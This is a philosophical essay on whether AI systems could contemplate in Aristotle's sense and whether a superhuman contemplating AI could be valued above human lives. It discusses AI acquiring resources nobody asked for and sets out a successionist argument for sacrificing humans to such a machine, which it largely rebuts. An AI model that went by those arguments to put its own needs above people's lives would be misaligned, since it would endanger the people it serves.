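Aristotle argues in *De Anima* III.4 that the intellect can think about everything, so it must have no character of its own that would get in the way, as a tinted lens alters the colours we see through it. A bodily organ would give it such a character, so it has no organ. As further evidence, he says that a dazzling light leaves us less able to see faint things, but thinking about something highly intelligible leaves us better able to think about lesser things.

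The argument is weak because a physical thing's own qualities don't limit what it can represent. The word "red" can be printed in black ink, and a computer's memory can store descriptions of every colour even though the chip has a colour of its own. Aristotle could answer that a description of a thing is not its form, and that the intellect *becomes* the form. But wax also receives the shape of a ring without the gold, and it understands nothing. Aristotle would have to explain what more the intellect does, and he adds little except that it understands.

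Aristotle held that the intellect has no bodily organ, but strokes and anaesthetics can stop people thinking, which suggests that the brain is an organ of thought as the eye is of sight. If a thinker with such an organ can't contemplate, no human ever has. Anyone who drops the requirement so that humans qualify can't then use it to exclude machines.

The need for images is easier to defend. Aristotle remarks in *On Memory* that when we draw a triangle for a proof, we draw it some definite size, although the size makes no difference. He thinks the same happens in the mind, where we consider a general truth by way of a particular picture. These pictures are left over from perception, so a system trained only on text would have none. One that also takes in photographs and sound has something closer to them, though Aristotle would deny that it perceives, since he thinks only animals do. Researchers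 could examine a system's calculations to see whether it works out general truths by way of particular cases. It would be harder to tell whether it pictures those cases, as a geometer pictures her triangle.

### Can an artefact have its own source of activity?

According to *Physics* II.1, a natural thing has a source of change and rest within itself. An oak grows because of what an oak is. A bed, as a bed, has no such source. Aristotle reports the argument that if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood put out a shoot, what came up would be wood, not a bed.

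In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) classes AI systems as artefacts, like the bed, but unusually complex ones with several layers. Chips are the material for a computing system, which is the material for a trained model, which is the material for a product. People impose an end at each layer, through training, deployment and use, and these ends can conflict.

His account also explains why an artefact might seem to have aims of its own. Aristotle says that if there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams, and he calls this hypothetical necessity. Similarly, if a system has to achieve a goal over a long period with scarce resources, it may have to acquire more, even though no designer told it to. Other surprises come from accident, as when a man goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. So if a system does something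 nobody intended, we can't infer that it has an inner source of activity.

Fourie is right about how Aristotle would classify present systems, but that doesn't rule out people making something with an inner source of activity, because Aristotle defines natural things by what is in them, not by where they came from. He believed that some shellfish and insects arise from mud or rotting matter, without parents. If chemists assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule and it fed, grew and divided, he would have good reason to call it alive.

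Tabaczek draws a contrast like Fourie's. He thinks natural things have goals of their own, while AI has only "teleonomy", behaviour directed at a goal because a program controls it. But Ernst Mayr, the biologist whose use of the word he follows, applied it to organisms. Mayr thought an action that comes from an animal's genetic code was "no more nor less purposive" than a computer's. So calling AI teleonomic does little to distinguish it from organisms.

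Present systems do fail this condition, for the ordinary reason that a model doesn't feed, grow or repair the machines it runs on, but depends on people to keep it going.

A thinker may not have to feed or perceive, since Aristotle's god is alive just because it thinks. By that reasoning, a machine that contemplated would also be alive, so we couldn't use a machine's lack of life to prove that it doesn't contemplate. Aristotle holds that perishable beings that reason also feed and perceive, but he gives no strong reason to rule out exceptions.

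### Thinking for its own sake

A geometer who thinks about a theorem only to win a prize is not contemplating it. AI systems usually work on problems because someone has asked them to, and they have their abilities because training rewarded certain results.

Being trained to think doesn't rule out thinking for its own sake. Many people came to love mathematics because a parent or teacher praised them for it, and Aristotle thinks we have to learn from an early age to enjoy the right things. It depends on what the thinker wants now. If a system with no task to do kept returning to a theorem it had already proved, without any reward, that would be some evidence that it wanted to think about it. But training could also produce this behaviour in a system that wanted nothing. To know whether it thinks for the sake of thinking, we would first have to know whether it has desires at all.

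### An AI proves a theorem about waves

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture. It says, roughly, that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time, so it is usually much less concentrated than at its peak. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to a Chinese news report, 杨's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), an OpenAI model produced a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026. The next day OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The key to the proof is a new auxiliary equation.

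The search for the proof was a process, because it was incomplete until the model found a proof and ended when it did. Aristotle would rank even a brilliant search below using knowledge one already has.

The proof is discursive, since it moves from premises to a conclusion in steps. But the text of the proof, which stays on a server whether or not anyone reads it, is not the activity of thinking, just as a house is not the activity of building.

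Checking the proof was also a process, which ended with a verdict. The checker doesn't need a concept of a wave, and it would accept the same argument about any other subject, given its premises. Its verdict is excellent evidence that the theorem is true, so in Aristotle's terms it establishes the fact, but the checker does not grasp the reason.

OpenAI seems to have seen that something was still missing. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it described its new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand the results. Studying the proof is again a process for the mathematicians in these groups. One of them contemplates the theorem only later, when she understands why waves can't stay focused for long and keeps thinking about it for its own sake.

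To do the same, the model would have to understand why the theorem is true, not only produce steps that establish it. For example, it would have to see what the auxiliary equation contributes and why the proof would fail without it. It would then have to use this understanding after finishing the proof, without seeking a further result. The proof shows that the model can arrive at a very difficult truth, but not that it ever had this understanding or used it in this way.

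### Do AI systems understand their own proofs?

Aristotle offers a test of understanding near the start of the *Metaphysics*, where he says that the ability to teach a subject is a sign of knowing it.

An earlier OpenAI proof did badly on this test. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes reading an AI's solution to a quantum information theory problem that he had left open in 2016. The proof started where his own had stopped. It explained routine matters at length, then introduced the crucial idea deep in the paper as if it were obvious. Yuen thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon and still not know why anyone would have tried this approach. He spent an hour asking ChatGPT such questions and found the answers frustrating. He wrote that the Lean version "doesn't give me any understanding".

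Yuen wanted, in part, the reason for *trying* the approach, which is different from the reason the theorem is true. His experience also shows only that the system explained its proof badly, as many good mathematicians do.

Other mathematicians have had better results. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026 on an AI proof about prime numbers, which several people had since simplified. Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant version by talking to OpenAI's Astra model and said that "no human originality is claimed". An undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, used AI to help shorten the argument to three pages with more elementary methods. Bryce Kerr, who produced another version, first asks an AI for the "big picture" and returns with questions when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper.

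By Aristotle's test, some AI systems now show signs of understanding mathematics. The signs are not conclusive, because a system might have learned what good explanations look like without understanding them. But we judge human teachers by the same signs, and a system that can answer new questions about a proof and find a simpler one is doing much more than repeating it. Even so, this would be evidence only that the system has understanding, as a geometer does even when asleep, and not that it is contemplating what it understands.

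### The Thomist argument

Tabaczek mainly argues that intellect, consciousness and free will belong to an immaterial soul, which no arrangement of matter can produce. He concludes that a machine, being only an arrangement of matter, can at most imitate understanding, however well it performs. He also cites a complaint from 2022, now well out of date, that the most articulate computers couldn't debate a sharp toddler, but he admits that this sort of argument is weaker because the field moves quickly.

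Aquinas argues that the intellect is immaterial because we understand universals. When matter takes on a form, the result is always something particular, such as the roundness of this coin. A geometer, however, understands circles in general. If her intellect were material, he thinks, it could receive only the form of some particular circle. The argument assumes that a thought about all circles can't itself be a particular thing. But a teacher can use one particular triangle on a blackboard to prove something about every triangle.

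The philosopher James Ross gave a better argument in "Immaterial Aspects of Thought" (1992). Suppose an adding machine has never dealt with a number above a certain size. Everything it has done fits the rule for addition, but also fits a different rule that matches addition up to that size and differs above it. Ross argues that nothing physical about the machine settles which rule it follows. He concludes that a person's thinking can't be purely physical, because a person who adds really is adding.

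If this is sound, it applies to a proof checker and to the most advanced AI as much as to an adding machine. But a person's past sums fit both rules too. Ross answers that we can't coherently deny that we add or reason validly, because denying it would require reasoning. That is a good reason to believe that people follow definite rules, but it doesn't explain how an immaterial intellect would let them do so. Until someone explains that, the argument gives us little reason to think that matter is the obstacle.

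Aquinas doesn't think thought requires flesh, since his angels have intellects but no bodies. He also believes God creates each human soul directly. Someone might therefore ask why God couldn't give a soul to a machine. Tabaczek could answer that a machine is a collection of parts and not one natural thing, so a soul would have nothing to unite with. The Thomist argument would then depend on the status of artefacts as well as on immateriality.

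### Do language models lack logos?

The Greek word *logos* covers both speech and reason. Aristotle says in the *Politics* that other animals have voices to express pleasure and pain, but only humans have *logos*, which lets them say what is harmful or unjust. In *The Human and the Mechanical*, Giannakidou and Mari (2024) argue that machines lack *logos* and so can't think or understand.

In one place they say that this is true by definition, because machines are inanimate and don't have language. That doesn't settle the question, because whether a machine could have language in the full sense is part of the dispute.

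Giannakidou and Mari's more substantial argument is that to assert something sincerely, a speaker has to judge that it is true. If I tell you that it is raining, I should have some evidence, such as having looked out of the window, and you can check by looking too. They think that people judge partly on evidence from the world and partly on private beliefs and preferences. In their view ChatGPT has neither, so it can't believe anything, or even lie or be mistaken.

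This was a reasonable objection to a program that only continued text. It is weaker against a system that sends a proof to a checker, learns that a step has failed and tries another. The system doesn't control the checker's result, which is evidence that serves much the same purpose in mathematics as looking out of the window. Private preferences also shouldn't count for much in mathematics, since a geometer's hope that her theorem is true is no evidence for it. The argument is stronger against the idea that a machine could have practical wisdom, which depends on caring about the right things.

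Giannakidou and Mari also note that children learn to speak from very little evidence. A child who says "growed" is applying a rule, because she has never heard an adult say it. They compare this kind of learning to Plato's theory that learning is recollecting what the soul knew before birth. Aristotle rejects that theory in *Posterior Analytics* II.19, where he finds it absurd that we could have such exact knowledge from birth without noticing. In this respect, a system that learns from examples is closer to his account than to Plato's, though it needs far more examples than a child does.

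Resting the case on *logos* raises a further problem. Aristotle's god contemplates forever without speaking or reasoning from premises. A being without *logos* might therefore contemplate too, even if it doesn't think as humans do.

### Does it matter what a thinker is made of?

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. Pain, for example, is whatever state injuries normally cause and which normally makes a creature cry out and pull away. A creature with a very different body could therefore also be in pain. Hilary Putnam, who introduced the modern theory, thought Aristotle had already seen that form matters more than material. Martha Nussbaum read *De Anima* in a similar way.

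Burnyeat attacked the functionalist reading of Aristotle in "Is an Aristotelian Philosophy of Mind Still Credible?", which he circulated in 1983. A functionalist needs both a mental state and a physical process that realises it but could have been different. Burnyeat argued that Aristotle has only the mental state. On this interpretation, when someone sees red, no physical process in her eye underlies the seeing. She simply becomes aware of red, because the flesh of animals is by nature capable of awareness. Burnyeat concluded that nobody since Descartes can believe in such matter, so we should give up Aristotle's philosophy of mind.

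Nussbaum and Putnam replied in "Changing Aristotle's Mind" (1992) that Aristotle does think a bodily change accompanies perception and emotion. They could point to anger, which he describes both as a desire to retaliate and as a boiling of the blood around the heart. On their view, we can't reduce the desire to the boiling, but the desire always exists in some material or other.

Aristotle's remarks on whether the material matters are mixed. In *Metaphysics* Z 11 he says that a circle can exist in bronze or stone, but he warns against treating a human being the same way, because an animal can't exist without parts that can do their work. In *De Anima* I.3 he mocks the idea that any soul could enter any body, comparing it to carpentry using flutes. But his reason in both passages is that the body must be able to do the job. A saw can't be made of wool, because wool won't cut, but he would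 not object to a new metal that cut as well as iron. If silicon can do what thinking requires, these passages give no reason to exclude it.

That is the best argument for machine contemplation in Aristotle, but it has two limits. The first is that functionalism alone doesn't imply that a computer can think. By 1992 Putnam had given up his earlier claim that mental states are like the states of a computer program, so he could say that thinkers might be made of many materials without saying that running the right program is enough for thought.

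The debate was mainly about perception, and Aristotle treats intellect as an exception. If intellect has no bodily organ, then no arrangement of matter explains thinking, whether the matter is silicon or flesh. He held that reason enters the human embryo from outside, but he never says what sort of body it could enter.

### What could we test?

We can test a system for understanding at least as well as we test students. An examiner could remove one assumption from the local smoothing theorem and ask the system where its proof fails, or ask it to teach the argument to someone who must then solve a new problem. We can also observe whether the system maintains itself. Researchers could look inside it to see whether it works through particular cases, and whether it keeps using a theorem when it has nothing left to prove. Evidence that it thinks for the sake of thinking would be much weaker, because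 training can produce the same signs in a system that doesn't.

No experiment could show that an intellect has no organ, or that it becomes the form it thinks about instead of representing it accurately. These conditions depend on a theory of form and matter that few philosophers now accept. The rule that only natural things have an inner source of activity belongs to the same theory, though we can observe part of it.

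Someone who accepts Aristotle's whole theory should say that no machine contemplates, because the theory requires an intellect that works without a bodily organ. Most people now would drop that requirement for human beings, and without it there is no such general reason to exclude machines. The AI that proved the local smoothing conjecture may well understand something of what it proved. But nobody has shown that it wants anything, or that it kept thinking about waves after finishing the proof.

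## Does this tradition support valuing a superhuman AI above human lives?

Suppose that somebody builds a machine that contemplates, and that it contemplates better than any human being. An admirer of Aristotle might argue that it matters more than we do:

1. Contemplation is the best activity.
2. Beings rank by their share in contemplation.
3. An artificial intellect could have a greater share in it than any human being.
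4. A being that ranks higher has a stronger claim to what it needs.
5. We may therefore give up human lives for the sake of such an intellect.

The first two steps have some support in *Nicomachean Ethics* X.8, where Aristotle says that the god's contemplation is more blessed than any other activity, and that the human activity most like it is the happiest. The third step is plausible if machines can contemplate at all, since a machine needs no sleep and might understand proofs too long for any person to follow. We can grant all three to see whether the rest follows.

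### Worthy successors

Successionism is the view that it could be good or acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, promotes a version of it on his podcast, The Trajectory, whose stated aim is to ask "what's after man" and how we should "define and create a worthy successor". One episode, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, is an interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, who believes that humanity is "just a stepping stone" to a new form of intelligence. The title makes consciousness the condition for stepping aside. The Aristotelian argument has a stricter condition, contemplation, which a conscious machine might not meet.

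Other guests mean something milder. In The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the successor as a civilisation, which could presumably still include people. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it. They consider a successor only if something like an incurable virus brings us close to extinction.

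The podcast's stated aims don't mention Aristotle. An Aristotelian could offer the five-step argument to successionists, but they might prefer to argue from pleasure or from the future course of evolution.

### From a higher rank to a stronger claim

The fourth step needs the most defence. A better kind of being might have no stronger claim to anything, and we don't usually think excellence gives a person a stronger claim to stay alive. If a great astronomer and her cook are both starving and have only one loaf, her understanding of the heavens is no reason to give her all of it.

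Aristotle sometimes connects merit with what people should receive. He thinks the best flutes should go to the best flute-player. In *Eudemian Ethics* VIII.3 he adds that what accords with worth is just, and that a person of complete virtue is worthy of wealth and power. A successionist could argue that electricity should likewise go to the best contemplator.

But the best player should get the best flutes because flutes are for playing. A hospital's electricity is for keeping patients alive, so the same reasoning does not give it to the most intelligent machine. The person who deserves wealth in the *Eudemian* passage also has all the particular virtues, including justice, and does fine things with what he has. A machine might understand the first principles of the universe without being just at all, so its understanding would not necessarily make it deserving in this sense.

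Even a stronger claim may not entitle a being to what other people need to live. A hospital treats the patient with the most urgent need first, but it is not allowed to take a healthy visitor's kidneys to save that patient. To reach the fifth step, a successionist must add the premise that a strong enough claim does give a being this entitlement.

Our treatment of animals makes this harder to dismiss. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) describes a runaway trolley that will kill a person unless we divert it towards five sheep. Most of us would divert it. If our superior minds entitle us to do so, beings with minds far superior to ours might conclude that they may sacrifice many of us to save one of themselves, or even eat us.

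Aristotle seems vulnerable to this reply, since he says in the *Politics* that nature made the other animals for us. But he bases that claim on the food supply, not on our intelligence, and he forbids hunting human beings for food or sacrifice. The reply is more troubling for someone who thinks she may eat trout because they are stupid. She needs to explain why a difference in intelligence matters so much between her and the trout but would not matter between a machine and her.

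### Things we honour and things we praise

A successionist might say that a mind so far above ours deserves more than the consideration we give one another. In *The Nicomachean Ethics* I.12, Aristotle distinguishes things we praise from things we prize or honour. We praise a just person for his actions, and a good runner because he is related in some way to something good and important. When we praise something, we always measure it by something else. Aristotle therefore finds it absurd to praise the gods, because we would be measuring them by our own standard. We call them blessed and happy instead.

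Happiness also belongs among the things we honour, because nobody praises it the way they praise justice. Aristotle approves of the method of Eudoxus, who argued that pleasure must be better than the things we praise because it is good but not praised. Aristotle adds that we do everything else for the sake of a happy life, and that the cause of goods is something "prized and divine".

Aristotle says that we do everything for the sake of a happy life, which is something people can live. He says that we honour the gods, but he doesn't say that we do everything for them. So even if a godlike machine deserved honour, it wouldn't follow that we should do everything for its sake. Aristotle also says that we call "the most godlike of men" blessed, but he never suggests that other people should die for them.

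The chapter does support a weaker conclusion. If a machine really were godlike, it would be a mistake to value it only for the drugs it designed for us, because that would measure it by our standard. It would be better to honour it for how well it lived, which would not require giving it electricity.

### A god who needs nothing

In the last chapter of the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle comes closer to telling people to promote contemplation. He says a virtuous person needs a standard for choosing wealth, friends and other natural goods, which benefit good people but can harm bad ones. A doctor similarly uses health as a standard for deciding how much food or exercise a patient should have. In H. Rackham's translation, *Eudemian Ethics Book 8* (1981), the best choice of these goods is whichever "will best promote the contemplation of God", and a choice is bad if it gives us too much or too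 little of something and so hinders us from serving and contemplating God.

Just before this, Aristotle explains that God rules as the end for whose sake practical wisdom issues commands, not by issuing them himself. Medicine likewise gives instructions for the sake of health. Aristotle adds that God needs nothing, so God can be the aim of what we do but can't benefit from it, just as someone may study astronomy for the sake of the stars without benefiting them.

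Unlike Aristotle's God, a machine that depends on a power station would benefit from what we gave it. Nothing Aristotle says about God as an aim implies that we should supply the needs of whatever ranks highest. A successionist could answer that the machine needs power only to contemplate God, and that by this standard we should promote such contemplation.

### Must we produce as much contemplation as possible?

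How good this answer is depends on which choices the standard covers. On the most restrictive reading, people should first acquire whatever they need for acting virtuously, and use the standard only for what is left. The standard would then apply only to goods that serve no fine purpose. But contemplation is a fine purpose, as Lee points out in *Virtue and Contemplation in Eudemian Ethics 8.3*, so the standard would stop applying to money as soon as somebody set it aside for contemplation.

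A less restrictive reading applies the standard to every choice of natural goods but not to other actions. Lee objects that a city may need ships and weapons to repel invaders, and the number of ships that best promotes contemplation might be too few to win. He concludes that the standard guides all virtuous actions. In his view, Aristotle mentions natural goods so often because he is correcting the Spartans, who thought virtue was for the sake of things like wealth and honour.

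Lee also takes Aristotle to mean that we should promote the *most* contemplation, which seems to favor a superhuman AI. But he distinguishes two ways of doing this. On the direct view, people should always do whatever produces the most contemplation, and everything else matters only as a means to it. On the indirect view, promoting the most contemplation is a standard that helps determine which states of character are virtues, and people then act from those virtues. A just person still chooses just actions for their own sake, and will not wrong her fellow citizens to produce more contemplation. Lee prefers the indirect view mainly because the *Eudemian Ethics* defines happiness as the activity of complete virtue, which includes justice as well as theoretical wisdom, so someone who sacrificed one for the other would not be happy.

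Aristotle doesn't say whose contemplation the standard covers. As Lee points out, he doesn't explain how to weigh other people's contemplation against one's own, or whether to add it up. Sarah Broadie allows that people might serve God by supporting theoretical studies in their city with money or laws. That could justify paying for an observatory, and perhaps for a machine. But to justify sacrificing a city, one would have to accept the direct view, add up contemplation across individuals, and include machines in the total. Aristotle states none of these assumptions, and his definition of happiness counts against the first.

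In *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, Aristotle is explaining why happiness is the most desirable thing for a person when he says that "of goods the greater is always more desirable", a line a successionist might look to for help. He has just said that a happy life must also be sufficient for the person's parents, children, friends and fellow citizens, and that we have to stop somewhere, because including descendants and friends of friends would make the series endless. Someone who wanted as much contemplation as possible in the universe would have no reason to stop at her fellow citizens.

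Aristotle's view of the universe also leaves little for a successionist to achieve. The divine intellect already engages in the best contemplation, and nobody can add to it or interrupt it. A new machine would only supply more of a lesser kind. Contemplating without pause would not make the machine's contemplation better either, if Aristotle is right that a good thing doesn't become better by lasting longer. A successionist could fairly reply that two good things may be better than one, even if neither improves by lasting. But then we would also have to count the good things in the lives of the people who died for the machine.

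### The good of a city

Aristotle says in *Nicomachean Ethics* I.2 that attaining the good for one person is worthwhile, but attaining it for a nation or for cities is "finer and more godlike". This is the successionist's best evidence that Aristotle cares about more than the happiness of the person acting. If a city's good matters more than one person's, the good of the universe might matter more still.

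The passage does show that numbers matter to some degree. But Aristotle says the good is the same for a city as for one person, and he calls it "the good for man". A city attains it when its citizens live well. He also says the city's good is a greater thing to attain *or to preserve*, which is a reason to protect a city from a single machine, however well the machine thinks.

The successionist could instead imagine a nation of a million machines, and we could no longer reply that she was sacrificing many for one. But according to this chapter, political science aims at the human good. She would need some other reason to think that politicians should produce a different kind of good by sacrificing their citizens.

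### Aquinas on creatures with intellects

Thomas Aquinas gives more thought than Aristotle to what makes the whole universe good. In the *Summa Contra Gentiles* II.46, he argues that the universe could not be perfect without some creatures that have intellects, and that these creatures rank highest in it. In III.79, he argues that higher intellects should govern lower ones (both chapters are in *Contra Gentiles*, 2021). A successionist could combine these arguments to claim that the universe is better for having intellects and that the greatest created intellect should be in charge.

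But in the first chapter Aquinas explains why God created beings with intellects, and humans already have intellects. The second chapter is about governing others, which is different from using them up. A mayor who killed citizens for his own benefit, as a shepherd may kill sheep for food, would not be governing them.

Aquinas rules out the successionist's conclusion more directly in III.112, part of the abridged translation *Of God and His Creatures*. He argues that God cares for rational creatures for their own sakes, and for other creatures for the sake of rational ones. A rational creature controls its own actions, whereas other creatures are more like instruments, which people look after for the sake of whoever uses them. He compares the universe to an army, in which the soldiers win the victory and the grooms and armourers are there for the soldiers. Only creatures with intellects can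 reach God, the end of the universe, by knowing and loving him, so the good things God gives them are not "for the profit of any other creature".

It is hard to use Aquinas to justify sacrificing humans to a machine. On his view, a machine without an intellect is an instrument, while God cares for one with an intellect for its own sake. But God also cares for human beings for their own sakes, and his gifts to them are not for the machine's benefit. Aquinas says that rational creatures also contribute to the perfection of the universe, but he denies that any of them therefore exists for another's benefit.

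His argument depends on his belief in providence. Part of it also relies on a comparison with slaves, whom he says governments provide for only so that the free can use them. He uses the same distinction to argue that killing animals is not unjust. A person who rejects these views can still learn from the structure of his argument, which gives rational creatures a protection that doesn't weaken when a more rational one appears.

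### Could a machine have superhuman moral standing?

Modern philosophers tend to ask about a being's moral standing, which is how much its interests count for its own sake. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes three ways a future being might have more of it than we do.

A superhuman AI might be worth more than a human because it has much more of something that already matters, such as pleasure, rationality or friendship. The Aristotelian argument takes this form, with contemplation as what matters. Schwitzgebel's main reply is that we don't give more consideration to people who feel more joy, reason better or produce more. There may be a threshold above which everyone counts equally, in which case a superhuman AI would be our equal. Even Aristotle's theory of slavery has such a threshold, since under it a brilliant machine would have no right to own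 a person who can run her own life.

Sceptics may find it suspicious that humans put the threshold just low enough to include themselves. Similarly, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) think it would be a strange coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be the most efficient at turning resources into welfare or moral status. But we can believe that everyone who can run her own life counts equally without believing that humans have the best possible minds. Infants are a harder case, since they can't yet run their own lives. Schwitzgebel suggests that humans who don't reach the threshold may count equally for some other reason, such as belonging to humanity.

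He also sees two ways a being could count for more than we do despite the threshold. It might have so much more of what matters that it differs from us in kind. Or it might be formally our equal but deserve more in practice, just as a utilitarian can give a mouse's interests equal consideration and still save a human instead, because the human's experiences are richer.

The second possibility is that a machine has some important capacity that we can't imagine, just as a sea turtle can't understand cryptocurrency. This fits Aristotle's view better, because he ranks living things by which powers they have, and on some readings his god's thinking differs in kind from ours. But it would be very difficult to act on, because we could not tell a machine that had such a capacity from one that had only learned to claim it.

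Schwitzgebel's last possibility is that we can't count the machines. A system might split into a hundred copies and later merge again, and there may be no definite answer to whether it deserves the consideration due to one person or to a hundred. If the hundred copies understand the same theorem, it also isn't clear whether there are a hundred contemplations or one. Averroes might have said one, because he thought that all human beings share an intellect.

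Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient". They mostly discuss "super-beneficiaries", which get far more well-being than we do from the same resources. For example, if the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. On a simple utilitarian view, they say, we ought to give super-beneficiaries everything and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful. They instead prefer a compromise in which 99.99% of resources go to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans, who could still be very well off because digital minds would make the world much richer.

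The utilitarian argument assumes that we should increase the total welfare of all beings, a claim Aristotle doesn't make. It doesn't need a ranking of kinds. Shulman and Bostrom also consider an Aristotelian view, on which a being flourishes by realising its own nature. They think a digital mind could do this at least as well as we can, but they find it less clear what radically superhuman flourishing would be. Their doubt is reasonable. If a machine and a woman each live perfectly as members of their own kind, this view gives us no way to decide which of them should get the electricity they both need.

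*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* contains an argument for favouring superior beings even if we aren't sure that they count for more. Suppose that we can rescue either an ordinary human or a "post-human" with far greater mental powers. If the post-human's status is at least as high as the human's, rescuing the human might be wrong but rescuing the post-human can't be. This is persuasive only if we know that the post-human's status isn't lower. We don't know that about a machine, which may have no interests at all, so rescuing the machine could also be wrong.

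It might be wiser not to create beings of higher status than ours. Nicholas Agar argues that we have good reason not to, because ordinary humans would then be the worst off. Ingmar Persson replies that Agar is biased, since these beings would sacrifice us only when morality allowed it. Persson is right that we could not complain if they were entitled to sacrifice us, but their higher rank doesn't show that they would be entitled to. Ober and Tasioulas also advise against creating such beings, partly for the machines' sake.

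### The machine and the city

A hypothetical desert city of 200,000 people has one power station and one reservoir. A machine there contemplates the first principles of the universe without pause, and everyone knows that it really is contemplating. After an accident, the machine will stop unless it gets all the city's power and water. The people can't leave, and they will die if it gets them.

On the inclusivist reading of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, just action is part of happiness, and no amount of contemplation makes up for injustice. On this reading, a city should keep its water even if a superhuman AI could use it to contemplate.

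The intellectualist reaches the same result less comfortably. On his reading, a person's happiness consists in her own contemplation. If the engineer at the reservoir gives the water to the machine, she will lose her own life and won't gain the machine's happiness. Suppose instead that she controls the reservoir from far away and has nothing to lose. The strict intellectualist may struggle to explain why she must not kill the citizens, just as he struggles with the philosopher who robs an orphan. But he gives her no reason to kill them for the machine. (If it offered her twenty years of leisure in return, he would be in more trouble.)

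Thomas Nagel's reading is more favourable to the machine, because he thinks the ordinary human good should not be our main goal. A citizen who agreed might give up her own share of the water, as some people have risked their lives for science. But Nagel says only that people should identify with the highest part of *themselves*, which doesn't entitle her to give up her neighbours' shares. She also can't tell them that they will live on in something better, since Aristotle thinks nobody would choose to have every good on condition of becoming someone else.

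The *Eudemian* standard provides the strongest case for giving the machine the water. If the standard means we should directly produce as much contemplation as possible, no matter who does it, and most of the citizens never contemplate, the machine should have the water. On Lee's indirect reading, a virtuous person promotes contemplation only by acting virtuously, so the city should keep the water. Lee's reading fits the rest of the *Eudemian Ethics* much better.

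If Aristotle believes in absolute goodness, as Baker argues, the machine might be better than any citizen, but we would still need a reason to think that better things may take what others need. The case for obeying a godlike king doesn't justify giving the machine the water, because a king rules for the good of his subjects. Nor is the machine's way of life especially godlike, since it depends on so much water. In *Whether Pleasure or Contemplation is the Highest Good*, an English text of Book X, Aristotle says that a person needs few external things while contemplating, and that they may even get in the way. The citizens need water too, but nobody proposes letting 200,000 people die so that one citizen can contemplate.

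The case for running the machine is stronger if the city has power to spare. Even on the most restrictive reading of the *Eudemian* standard, people who have what they need for acting well should use the rest to promote contemplation. They might start with their own, by building a library, but if Broadie is right that they can also serve God by supporting other people's studies, they could reasonably keep the machine running instead of lighting a stadium. If the machine has interests, that would be a further reason to keep it running. In a very rich world, this might divide resources much as Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would, though the city would still come first in a drought.
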